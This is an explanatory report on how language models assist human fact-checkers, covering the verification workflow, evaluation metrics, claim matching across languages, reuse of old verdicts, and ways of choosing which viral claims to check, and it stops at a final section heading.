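# Human-AI augmentation in fact-checking: what language models can do and what still needs human judgement

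## The fact-checking workflow and the idea of augmented intelligence

Fact-checking is the practice of testing public claims against evidence and publishing the result. A claim is a statement about the world that evidence can support or contradict. The verdict is the fact-checker's conclusion about the claim, such as true, false, misleading or unproven. Since the 1920s, some American news magazines have employed people to check their own articles before printing. Independent fact-checkers instead check what politicians say and what circulates online, and their work became a distinct occupation only in the past 25 years or so. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a university centre that tracks the field, counted 437 active projects in 116 countries in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*).

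Most of these organisations now get some help from software. Of the 141 organisations surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% said they had built AI tools into their work and another 27.7% had tried them out. The tools increasingly include language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and can read, classify and write it. A model may look for repeats of an old falsehood, gather evidence or draft a paragraph, while people make some or all of the decisions. How well this division of work succeeds depends on what each step requires.

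### One claim, from broadcast to publication

Suppose a minister says on breakfast television that unemployment has halved since the government took office. The steps below for checking this claim are mostly those that 21 fact-checkers in 19 countries described to Micallef, Armacost and colleagues for *True or False* (2022).

Fact-checkers first have to find claims to check. They watch television and press conferences, use dashboards to follow social media accounts, and read what the public sends in. In Africa, Asia and Latin America, many false claims spread through WhatsApp, where outsiders cannot see them, so organisations there advertise a phone number where readers can forward suspicious messages. An Argentinian fact-checker reported more than 300 requests a day, too many for a person to manage. A Mexican fact-checker guessed that half of what readers send is relevant.

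Then the team decides whether to spend time on the claim. It drops opinions and most statements that no obtainable evidence could settle. It would keep "Unemployment has halved", because a statistical office publishes the figures. The team next weighs the claim's check-worthiness, meaning how much it deserves a fact-checker's time. Virality (how widely and how fast a claim is spreading) matters, but most of the people Micallef and colleagues interviewed gave more weight to the harm a claim could do. In larger organisations an editor sets the order of work, and in teams of four to six people everyone does.

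Before starting the research, a careful fact-checker looks for an earlier check of the same claim. Politicians repeat themselves, and Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* that a single article can answer many repetitions. They also warned that a claim about infection rates may be wrong today and correct next week. Similarly, last year's article on unemployment does not settle this year's claim. Even when an earlier check exists, most of Micallef's interviewees said they sometimes check claims that another organisation in their country has already covered, because the topic matters, readers keep asking or they want to add a different perspective.

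The ten fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) describe gathering evidence as the core of their job. They insist on primary sources, which for the minister's unemployment claim means the statistical office's tables rather than a newspaper's summary. The checker breaks the claim into smaller questions, such as which measure of unemployment the minister used, which month the comparison starts from, and whether people found jobs or stopped looking. The checker asks the minister's office where the number came from, waits for a reply, and then calls economists, preferably ones with opposing politics. Background information can show that an accurate figure is misleading.

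Suppose the rate did halve, but only if the count starts at the peak of a recession. Neither "true" nor "false" fits the claim well. Some organisations would choose a label such as "misleading". Others, including Full Fact in Britain, write the verdict as one or more sentences, which can separate the sound part of a claim from the unsound part. Several of Warren's interviewees struggled to explain how they get from evidence to verdict, and one called it instinct. They trust the group more than the individual, and at one Polish organisation the whole team has to agree before an article is published.

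The checker writes up the case with links to every source, and colleagues and editors then check whether the conclusion follows from the text. A Nigerian fact-checker told Micallef and colleagues that at least three co-workers read each report. Larger organisations often leave the final rating to the editors. The organisation then publishes the article on its website and on social media, where it usually reaches fewer people than the minister did.

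### Why checks arrive late

A fact-checker in Kyrgyzstan quoted by Micallef and colleagues estimated that most checks take two to three days, though an easy one takes an hour and a hard one a month or more. Much of the delay comes from waiting for other people to reply. Interviewees named their dependence on officials and outside experts as one of the main obstacles to doing more, and tools that read documents faster would not shorten that wait.

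For *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) collected 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories that spread on Twitter, now X, around the 2022 US midterm elections, and searched Google for a fact-check of each. They found one for 63 of the stories, or 47%. The median check came out four days after the story first appeared, and on average 79% of the posts about it were already up by then. This is stronger evidence than most because the researchers collected the rumours first, so their sample includes ones that fact-checkers missed, which a study built on fact-check archives would leave out. They counted only checks that appeared in the first ten search results, so real coverage may be somewhat higher.

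*Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) gives a milder figure. It tracked the online attention that claims drew in 2020 and found that, on average, a claim had already received 35% of its attention when the first check appeared. The two figures are hard to compare directly, because this one measures attention rather than posts and election rumours may fade faster than other claims. *The state of human-centered NLP technology for fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites practitioners' reports that a check has little effect on a false story unless it appears within the first few hours.

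The fact-checking workforce is shrinking. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had for years paid independent organisations to check posts. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) listed nearly 160 projects in that programme, about a third of those active worldwide. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. The International Fact-Checking Network found that Meta's share of the average organisation's revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and TikTok's from 11.9% to 5.1%. About 38% of organisations cut full-time staff, and 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Ryan counted 10 new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped.

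More cuts may follow. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta began testing a volunteer system in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing its paid programme there, but gave no date for the replacement. The shortage of people makes automation more attractive but also leaves fewer people to review its output.

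### Augmented intelligence

In augmented intelligence, AI makes recommendations and a person makes the decision. The phrase came to fact-checking from engineering and management research. *Automated Claim Matching with Large Language Models* (Choi and Ferrara, 2023) uses it, citing the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and a 2021 article by Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon on technology in organisations.

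Researchers were describing augmented intelligence in fact-checking before they used the term. Nakov and colleagues put "assisting human fact-checkers" in the title of a 2021 paper. A year later, Micallef and colleagues called for tools that would "augment" fact-checkers at each stage, and Das and colleagues wrote of helping people work faster without replacing them. Fact-checkers had pushed researchers in this direction. Fourteen of Micallef's 21 interviewees doubted that AI could automate their work, mainly because supplying context takes local knowledge, but most said they would be open to a tool that showed its sources and reasoning. Attitudes have changed little since, even as the tools have spread. In the network's 2025 survey, 73% of respondents expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and the share expecting it to take the lead had dropped from 12.9% to 5.8%.

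Choi and Ferrara argued that full automation could undermine the journalistic norms that make a fact-check trustworthy. Models can pick up the blind spots of the fact-checking archives they learn from, and their answers change with the wording of the request. Human oversight, meaning any arrangement that lets a person review, correct or stop a model's output, therefore remains "indispensable".

In their own experiments, Choi and Ferrara did not test whether human oversight is indispensable. They measured how well 2023 models could match tweets to debunked claims, in a system named FACT-GPT, and took the majority vote of paid crowd workers as the right answer. No fact-checker reviewed the output, so the results could not show whether review helps. Oversight is indispensable only if a model working alone makes mistakes that matter and the person reviewing its work notices them. Models have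 improved a great deal since 2023, which weakens the argument that they make such mistakes. That improvement does not obviously help reviewers notice the mistakes that remain, since a reviewer who seldom sees an error may stop looking for one.

### Four divisions of labour

Workflows differ in how much a person reviews before publication. At one end, the person works without AI, using a search engine and a telephone. That was ordinary practice until recently, but only 5.1% of organisations in the network's survey said they use no AI, down from 20% a year earlier.

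In the strict sense of augmented intelligence, the model makes recommendations and a person decides. At the Argentinian organisation in Micallef's study, software picks out factual statements from 30 media sources and the speeches of the president and parliament, and reporters and editors choose among them. Recommendations can also cover much later stages of the work, up to a proposed verdict with sources.

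A language model with web search can produce such a proposal. Without search, the model answers from patterns it learned in training and has no information about later events. With search, it turns the claim into queries, reads the pages a search engine returns, and either searches again or writes an answer with links. For the minister's claim, it might reach the official table in seconds. Each step can go wrong. Standard search engines, as Warren and colleagues note, rank pages for relevance, which does not guarantee that they are reliable. The decisive document may not be online, or the model may cite a page for something it does not contain. An American journalist in Warren and colleagues' study said she would open every source an AI tool cited before using its answer.

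In a third arrangement, the model writes a draft and a group of people accepts or rejects it. The main example is Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers propose short corrections to posts. AI programs can now submit drafts too. Volunteers write under pseudonyms, and no editor assigns or approves their work. Other volunteers rate each note, and a scoring algorithm checks for agreement between raters who usually disagree. A note that passes gets helpful status and becomes visible to everyone on X. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, puts the share of notes that are published at around 10%.

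Meta has copied X's Community Notes, and the early evidence suggests that volunteers and professionals correct different things. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on 3.0% of them. The figure for X was 20.5%. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its old fact-checking programme. Both can be true if volunteers are adding notes to posts other than the ones professionals check.

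Finally, the model can act while people audit samples of what it has done. Grok, the chatbot built into X, comes close to this arrangement. Users ask it under a post whether the post is true, and it answers in public without anyone approving the reply. *The collapse of trust in facts* (Watt and Riedlinger, 2026) recounts how, in June 2025, the Digital Forensic Research Lab studied over 130,000 posts about the Israel–Iran conflict and found that Grok routinely failed to tell real footage from AI-generated video. Grok has changed since then. But an audit amounts to oversight only if somebody can act on the findings, and the lab, as an outsider, could not withdraw any of Grok's replies.

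### Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy

Research on these tools uses four main measures of performance. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incoming posts repeat the minister's claim. A model flags 60 posts, of which 40 do repeat it, so it has raised 20 false alarms and missed 10 repeats.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged posts that are correct | 40 / 60 = 67% |
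| Recall | share of correct posts that the model flags | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 73% |
| Accuracy | share of all posts the model classifies correctly | (40 + 930) / 1,000 = 97% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it drops sharply if either is low. When a task has three or more labels, researchers often calculate these measures for each label and take the average, called a macro score.

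Accuracy can be misleading here, because a program that flagged nothing would score 95%. Verdicts have the same problem, because fact-checkers mostly write about claims that are wrong. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 115,952 professional verdicts from 39 organisations and found that only 8% were "true", so a program that labelled every claim "not true" would be right 92% of the time. The posts people ask about on X look quite different. When Grok gave a true-or-false answer about a post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Whether or not those answers were right, a high score on an archive of mostly wrong claims is weak evidence that a model can recognise true ones.

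The right balance between precision and recall depends on the stage of the workflow. When a model suggests claims to check, an editor can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, and Warren's interviewees did not much mind such errors. A published verdict that is wrong misinforms readers and can damage the trust that the fact-checking organisation depends on.

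## Matching new posts to claims already checked

False claims keep circulating after fact-checkers have debunked them. Some repeats are exact copies, but *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* described paraphrases and evolving variations as more common. It also noted that false claims often spread to other languages. Claim matching means finding new posts that repeat or contradict a claim already fact-checked.

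Using a language model to compare one post with each of 200,000 archived fact-checks would take 200,000 calls. Matching systems therefore use methods that need less computation to discard almost all the fact-checks, then use the language model to compare the post with the few that remain.

### From shared words to entailment

The cheapest stage counts shared words. BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores each fact-check in the archive against the post:

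score = Σ IDF(w) × f(w) × (k + 1) / [f(w) + k × (1 − b + b × L / A)]

The sum runs over the words w in the post. Here, f(w) is the number of times the word occurs in the fact-check, L is the fact-check's length, and A is the average length in the archive. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of fact-checks and n is the number that contain the word. If "unemployment" occurs in 400 of 200,000 fact-checks and "has" occurs in half of them, their weights are 6.2 and 0.7.

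The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition. With k at 1.2, a common setting, and a fact-check of average length, a word that occurs once adds its weight to the score. Ten occurrences add a little under twice the weight, and more repetition can never raise this above 2.2 times. The setting b, often 0.75, lowers the scores of long articles to offset the extra words they contain.

BM25 cannot recognise synonyms. "Joblessness is down by 50%" shares no word with "Unemployment has halved", so it scores zero. An embedding model handles synonyms by turning each text into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are nearly perpendicular.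 The system computes the archive's vectors once and reuses them for every new post. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in 20 languages. BM25 put a correct fact-check among its first ten results for 62% of posts, and the best embedding model did so for 84%.

General-purpose embeddings still separate claims that one fact-check could settle. In an example from *Claim2Vec* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026), a standard model split one such group into three, partly because some claims mentioned a "heart attack" and others "heart poison", and partly because one was in Serbo-Croatian. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga retrained the model on 28,000 pairs of matching claims. This increased the average distance (one minus cosine similarity) between non-matching claims from 0.42 to 0.52,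 while the distance between matching claims hardly changed, falling from 0.22 to 0.20.

An embedding model processes the post and the fact-check separately. A second model, the reranker, can then process each promising pair together and put the candidates in a better order. This takes more computing because the system has to process every pair afresh. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) uses the same two steps for a different task, finding the scientific paper behind a social media claim.

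Finally, a language model classifies the relation between the post and each remaining claim. One way to do this is textual entailment, which tests whether one statement, if true, makes another true, false or neither. The order of the statements matters, because "Unemployment has halved in every region" entails "Unemployment has fallen", but not the reverse. The task does not require checking whether either statement is true.

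### FACT-GPT, the 2023 starting point

Choi and Ferrara built FACT-GPT to test this last step. They collected 1,225 claims about COVID-19 from 2020 and 2021 that fact-checkers had labelled plainly false, leaving out any that referred to an image, video or link. They then searched nearly 87 million tweets for one to pair with each claim. They used BM25 to pick the 1,000 closest tweets posted within two weeks of the claim's first appearance, reordered them with an embedding model, and included the top tweets in the test.

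Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each pair ten times, five times with the tweet first and five with the claim first. A pair counted as entailment if the majority chose that label in either order, and as contradiction only if the majority chose it in both. The rest counted as neutral. Overall, 64.6% of pairs were entailment, 29.8% neutral and 5.6% contradiction.

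To train smaller models, Choi and Ferrara had GPT-4 write tweets that supported, contradicted or had no bearing on the claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70b, an openly available model from Meta, wrote other sets. GPT-3.5-Turbo performed best when trained on GPT-4's tweets, with an accuracy of 0.78, a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.67, the last two averaged over the three labels. Its accuracy was only 0.61 when it was trained on its own tweets. Llama-2-7b, a much smaller model, reached 0.74 with GPT-4's tweets, so the quality of the training examples mattered more than the size of the model.

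A program that always answered "entailment" would have had an accuracy of about 0.65. The best model beat that by 13 points, while the GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on its own tweets fell below it. FACT-GPT compares better on averaged recall, where the fixed answer would get only 0.33. The best model had clearly learned to tell the labels apart, but not well enough to work without human supervision.

Choi and Ferrara called this performance "comparable to human ratings". That comparison requires scoring individual crowdworkers against the majority as well, but they report no such scores. The test may also have been easier than real use. Each training set held 3,675 tweets per reading order, exactly three for each of the 1,225 claims, so the models were apparently trained and tested on the same claims, though with different tweets. In real use, they would not have been trained on a claim that first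 appeared last week.

### Matching across languages

Two years later, retrieval within one language was close to solved on standard tests. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which systems had to find the right fact-check for a social media post and could return ten candidates. When the post and fact-check were in the same language, the winning system succeeded for 96% of posts on average across ten languages, compared with 81% for BM25 using English translations. When the fact-check could be in a different language, the success rates were 86% for the winner and 60% for BM25.

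The averages combine tasks of very different difficulty. Systems searched 583 claims in Thai and 686 in Malay, but more than 145,000 in English. The winner found a match for every Malay post, 99% of the Thai ones and 92% of the English ones. Peng and colleagues attribute generally weaker results in Turkish and Polish to the lack of training examples in those languages. The size of the archive probably matters too, since the winner did slightly worse in English than in Polish. In the cross-language part, most pairs had English on one side, and by far the largest group matched Hindi posts to English fact-checks, so the 86% is weak evidence about matching Thai posts to Turkish fact-checks.

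Extra stages did not always help. One team reranked its candidates with a large language model and another used embeddings alone, but both scored 94% within one language. The contest could not measure false alarms, because every post in it had a match in the archive.

Telling real matches from near misses was harder. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested seven openly available models on 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checked claims in 20 languages. An embedding model had chosen the pairs for their similarity, and human annotators judged only 16% of them relevant. The best models reached a macro F1 slightly above 0.80, compared with about 0.46 for always answering "irrelevant", which is a more convincing lead than FACT-GPT's. Scores fell by about 4.5 points on average when post and claim were in different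 languages. Translating everything into English first usually helped, especially with less widely used languages and smaller models.

The researchers then read 420 of the models' mistakes. In about 65% of them, the model had labelled a pair relevant only because both texts were about the same topic, often COVID-19 or vaccination, or quoted the same person. These models date from before mid-2024. Newer ones make this mistake less often, but they are expensive to run on every post, and some reject many real matches.

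### When matches are rare

About 65% of FACT-GPT's test pairs were matches. In a live stream of posts the share is tiny, so a larger proportion of the same model's matches would be false. Suppose a system monitors 10,000 posts, of which 100 repeat a known claim. With a recall of 90%, it finds 90 of those repeats. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900 posts, so more than half of the posts it flags are false matches.

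| Repeats among 10,000 posts | True matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The model is equally good in every row, and only the share of posts that repeat a checked claim changes. A precision figure from a balanced test therefore cannot predict precision in use.

In the third row, a fact-checker who reviews every match reads 189 posts instead of 10,000. If the system attached old verdicts without review, 99 people would see a correction of a claim they had never made. Either way, the ten repeats the system missed go unnoticed, because a reviewer sees only the flagged posts.

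Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) measured a drop of this kind in *Community Notes Across Platforms*. They searched Bluesky, a rival social network, for posts to which Community Notes with helpful status on X also applied. Filters based on length, shared words and embeddings cut each million Bluesky posts to about 10,700. For each remaining post, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the three most similar notes applied. Its precision was 96% on a test set with equal numbers of applicable and inapplicable notes. They then ran the whole system on 1.78 million posts from two days in May 2026, reviewed a sample of 186 English matches and accepted 135 (72.6%).

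The filters had raised the share of real matches in what reached the language model, so precision would presumably have fallen further without them. They also keep the price down. Processing a million posts cost about $151, almost all of it for the language model's judgements.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved its high precision through strict matching, which also led it to reject 35% of the notes that did apply in the balanced test. The cheaper GPT-5 Nano rejected only 11%, but its precision was 76%. Arora and colleagues preferred the stricter model because their prototype posts notes publicly. A newsroom where someone reviews every match might reasonably choose GPT-5 Nano.

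They also traced where matches were lost. Of 906 Bluesky posts with a known applicable note, 897 passed the filters with the right note among the top three candidates, and the language model accepted the match for 635. The search therefore lost 1% of the matches and the model wrongly rejected another 29%, for a measured recall of 70%. Real recall is probably lower, because the researchers had used similar search methods to find the 906 posts.

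### Where matching breaks

People change claims as they pass them on. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o imitate such edits and measured how much they lowered the right fact-checks in the search results, on a scale where 100 means they come first. In one dataset of tweets, putting the whole claim in capitals lowered an older embedding model's score by 35 points, and adding a "not" lowered another model's by 27. NV-Embed-v2, a much larger model, lost less than one point in either case.

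Larger models still have this problem. When the researchers replaced every name in a claim, NV-Embed-v2 lost 13 points on a second dataset, and a strong reranker recovered hardly any of the loss. NV-Embed-v2 also did worse on unfamiliar material, scoring 98 on the first dataset but 64 on claims supplied by Meedan, a non-profit that helps fact-checkers run tip lines on WhatsApp and elsewhere. Those claims were longer, covered other topics and came from a different period. When GPT-4o rewrote each claim in a standard form before the search, a smaller model's score on the Meedan claims rose from 53 to 58.

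**Negation** matters in the entailment step but should not affect the search. A search for "Vaccinated people do not emit Bluetooth signals" should find the fact-check of the claim that they do. If the entailment step then misses the "not", the system will label a true statement "false". FACT-GPT's test contained only 69 contradictions, too few for a firm conclusion about how well models detect negation. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, the reranker made NV-Embed-v2's results on negated claims worse. The complete system scored almost 8 points lower with a "not" added to the claims than on the original wording.

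**Changed names, places and dates** create a similar conflict. Magomere and colleagues treat a claim as the same if someone changes "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study", since the same fact-check would help. But "Unemployment has halved in Spain" and "Unemployment has halved in Portugal" differ by one word and need different statistics. A model that learns to overlook names will recognise more altered versions of checked claims, but it will also wrongly match more claims about different countries.

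Differences in time are at least as hard to handle. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a note corrects a post about today's temperature, and the new post gives a forecast for tomorrow. The place and the number are the same, but the note does not refute the forecast. Embeddings are particularly poor at dates. When Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues used an embedding model to search for fact-checks from a given period, only 2% of its results overlapped with those it produced after an ordinary date filter. A tool can use the ordinary filter, but it also has to identify which date a post is about.

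Sometimes a post doesn't name its subject. Arora and colleagues describe a post complaining that "that guy" was sorry only because he got caught. The model filled in a celebrity's name from a note about that celebrity's apology and matched the post to the note.

Jokes can pass an entailment test. One tweet in Choi and Ferrara's paper reads "omg my dad got vaccinated yesterday and I just connected him to bluetooth". Taken literally, it implies that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and in the paper's sample answer a model labels the tweet as entailing that claim. Most readers would see a joke, but someone else might post the same sentence in earnest, so the wording alone cannot show whether a post is a joke. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) describe a system that has the model check the account's profile for signs of parody and the replies for signs that other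 people took the post as a joke.

Text-only methods fail on **old photographs with new captions**. In the collection behind the SemEval contest, roughly 15% of the links between posts and fact-checks depended on something visible in an image or video. Arora and colleagues set aside a much larger share of the Community Notes they collected, 398 of 961 English examples, for the same reason. X already shows some notes on other posts that contain the same image or video. But a person still has to read the caption, because a photograph of a 2015 flood can be accurate in a post about 2015 and misleading in one that presents it as taken this morning.

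### Reusing an old verdict

After the system proposes a match, a person has to decide whether the old verdict applies to the new post. They have to check that the post's author is asserting the claim, that it concerns the same people, place and period, and that the evidence has not changed since the first check.

A fact-check can become outdated when the evidence changes, even if new posts repeat the claim word for word. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Facebook's policy on posts saying that people had made the COVID-19 virus in a lab. In April 2020 the company considered this false and was deleting such posts. On 27 May 2021 it allowed them again, because the idea that the virus came from a laboratory had begun to attract serious attention. A matching system could have correctly linked a post from June 2021 to the old claim, but applying the old decision to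 that post would have been a mistake. Community Notes are especially prone to this problem because nobody updates them when circumstances change, and they often leave out the date to which they apply.

A verdict may also fit only part of a post. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues built a tool that retrieves old fact-checks, summarises them and proposes a verdict on the new post. In their example, the post combines a debunked story about deaths from a 1918 flu vaccine with a statement about compulsory masks. The model labels the post false, but its explanation identifies the part about masks as true. A fact-checker who copied only the label would be calling a true statement false.

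People find these decisions hard as well. When two of the researchers independently judged the matches from the live Bluesky test, they agreed on only 74%. Of the 48 disagreements, 13 came from careless reading and 14 from doubt about whether the post made a factual claim. The two settled every case by discussion, so the 72.6% precision figure depends on judgements that other reviewers might make differently. Arora and colleagues suggest asking first whether the post concerns the same person and event, and only then whether the correction answers what the post says. They propose this for models, but it would also suit a checklist for human reviewers.

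Accurate matching makes corrections faster. Of the 340 claims with notes that Arora and colleagues followed, 140 appeared on Bluesky within the two weeks they examined. Almost half of the matching posts appeared after a note was already available, so a correction could have been added immediately. For the others, the median wait for a note was about half a day.

### How little the archives overlap

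A match is possible only if somebody has already checked the claim, and fact-checkers' archives overlap little. In *FACTors*, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) collected 118,112 English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations. These covered 113,762 different claims, of which only 2,977 (2.6%) had been checked by more than one organisation.

This is probably an underestimate. The researchers counted two claims as the same only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.88, a strict threshold that they chose to avoid false matches, and they did not review the results by hand. The share of matches depends heavily on the threshold. *Lost in translation* (2023), a study of fact-checks from around the world, found that about 32% of fact-checks matched at least one other at a threshold of 0.8, 11.7% at 0.875 and 7% at 0.9.

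Fact-checkers' work overlaps far more on prominent claims. In the election rumours studied by Wack and colleagues, only 22% of the stories were checked by just one organisation, and the best-known and most easily debunked ones were checked by several at once. Fact-checkers seem to work alone on the less prominent stories.

An organisation that searches only its own archive will miss most of the checks others have done. A shared archive would find more, and with good cross-language matching it could include work in languages the team cannot read. Volunteers' checks would add to it too. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared tweets that had Community Notes with tweets that users had answered with a link to a professional fact-check, and found that only 0.9% had both. That figure counts individual tweets, so the two groups may have addressed the same claims in different tweets.

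When fact-checking organisations pool their archives, their verdicts do not always agree. Altuncu and colleagues cite a comparison of two American fact-checkers that found 77 overlapping checks, with matching verdicts in 49. A Brazilian study found matching verdicts in 97 of 142. Much of the disagreement may come from different rating scales. Another team compared 749 matching claims from Snopes and PolitiFact and found only one real conflict after allowing for the scales. A person reusing another organisation's verdict still needs to read the article that explains it.

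Even a pooled archive leaves most claims unmatched. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) reports a test of 1,000 claims on Google Fact Check, a search engine for fact-checks from many publishers. Only 158 of the claims returned any results, though 94% of the 289 English results were relevant. Some of the other claims may also have been checked, since the tool finds an article only if the publisher has added a special tag to the page. Fact-checkers still have to decide which claims without an existing verdict are worth checking from scratch.

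## Estimating virality and choosing which claims to check

A fact-checking team with twenty claims and time for two has to ask whether each claim can be checked, whether it is spreading, and whether it would do harm if people believed it. Content often meets some of these criteria but not others. A music video can draw millions of views without containing any claim. "Unemployment has halved" is easy to check and many people will have heard it, but it is unlikely to get anyone hurt. A rumour that a named man kidnaps children may get him killed even if it reaches only one village.

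Software often fails to separate how popular a post is from whether it contains a claim worth checking. Facebook gave the organisations in its fact-checking programme a queue of posts that users had reported or an algorithm had selected. For Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), Phoebe Arnold interviewed 19 fact-checking organisations, and many complained that the queue favoured popular posts whether or not they contained a claim. The queue included advertisements, music videos and accurate news stories. One fact-checker estimated that roughly 30% of the posts were checkable, up from none a year earlier.

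### Can anyone check it?

Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington built ClaimBuster, the best-known early tool for scoring check-worthiness, in the mid-2010s. People sorted more than 20,000 sentences from US presidential debates into three groups: non-factual sentences, unimportant factual ones and factual ones worth checking. A classifier trained on these examples estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a new sentence is to be worth checking. For example, "Unemployment has halved" should get a high score, and "I love this country" should get a low one.

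CheckThat!, a yearly contest that began in 2018, turned choosing which claims to check into a ranking problem. In its first edition, systems ranked the sentences of political debates, and the organisers treated those FactCheck.org had checked as the right answers. They scored each ranking by average precision, the mean of the precision at each right answer's place. If a debate has three right answers and a system puts them in places 1, 3 and 10, the precision at those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, and the average is 0.66.

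Labels of this kind record what one organisation did, which depends on its staff and workload that week as well as on the sentence. A sentence marked as not worth checking may be one that nobody had time for. Liu, Das and colleagues noted in *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking* (2023) that claim-detection tools struggled to match fact-checkers' own sense of what deserves a check, and such labels may be part of the reason. The tools also had trouble with tweets. In *COVID-19 was a FIFA conspiracy #curropt* (2022), which combined ClaimBuster with a virality model, ClaimBuster mistook claims for non-claims much more often than the reverse, and missing a claim is the more serious error at this stage.

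Current language models do not need a training set of debate sentences. An editor can write the team's criteria into the instructions, for example "include statements about public spending, ignore predictions", and ask for a label and a reason. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by members of the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, describes an AI writer that drafts notes for X. The team instructs one of the writer's models to assess whether a post is misleading and whether any error is serious enough that readers would value a correction. The model can decline to write. In June 2026, the system produced no draft for about a third of the posts that reached this step from X's largest feed. The decision whether to write combines check-worthiness with a first guess at the verdict, so it would be a poor guide for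 an organisation that also wants to confirm true claims.

A model can recognise a factual claim from its wording, but whether anyone can check it also depends on the available evidence. For *Misinformation as a Harm* (2023), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 fact-checkers in 15 countries. One in South Africa rejected statements such as "a lot of people think guns should be banned", because nobody can say how many "a lot" is. A Ukrainian fact-checker asked a large foreign company for comment and received no reply. A minister's claim about unemployment is easy to check in a country with a good statistical office and perhaps impossible in one without. Convenience also affects which claims get checked. Full Fact found that monthly targets, including those in Facebook's programme, made straightforward claims attractive, so a tool trained on such choices would learn to select easy claims.

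### Measuring spread

The simplest measure of virality is a threshold. The organisations that Arnold interviewed gave examples such as 3,000 retweets or 5,000 shares. A post reaches a threshold only after many people have seen it, so speed is often more useful. A post with 5,000 shares after five days has averaged about 42 an hour. A post with 300 shares after one hour is below the threshold but spreading about seven times as fast. Fact-checkers can then compare the number of new shares from one hour to the next to see whether the post is still accelerating.

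Raw counts also favour large accounts. A post with 1.2 million views is close to normal for an account that usually gets a million, but a post with 80,000 views from an account that usually gets 2,000 has reached 40 times its normal audience and has probably spread beyond the author's followers. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) similarly adjusts for the size of the community where a meme appears.

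All of these measures track a single post, but a claim can also spread through many small ones. Fact-checkers told Full Fact about claims that appeared repeatedly in posts with fewer than a hundred shares each, which Facebook's queue did not count as viral. The makers of Trendolizer, a monitoring tool, described a death hoax in the Philippines that got a new web address each time someone shared it. If a fact-checker flagged one copy, 600 others might still be circulating. Claim-matching tools can count such copies together if they can find them.

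Organised groups can also make a claim look more viral than it is. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, often saw this and responded by monitoring what was shared by accounts it had already identified as belonging to real people.

On WhatsApp, fact-checkers count how many readers forward the same message to their tipline. The count includes only people who know about the tipline and are suspicious enough to use it, so it may miss a group in which everyone believes the rumour. The volume of tips can also become unmanageable. Maldita.es in Spain received a tip every 30 seconds at the height of the 2019 elections, and La Silla Vacía in Colombia had to close its tipline.

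Many fact-checkers relied on CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook, to monitor public posts. It could alert them when a post containing chosen words, such as "coronavirus" and "5G", gained engagement quickly. PolitiFact spent up to a day a week maintaining its lists there. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which academic and non-profit researchers can apply to use but most commercial newsrooms cannot. X had already ended free access to its data interface in 2023. Anyone can still read the share count on a single post, but finding out which of thousands of posts is growing fastest now requires payment or a successful application.

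### Predicting spread

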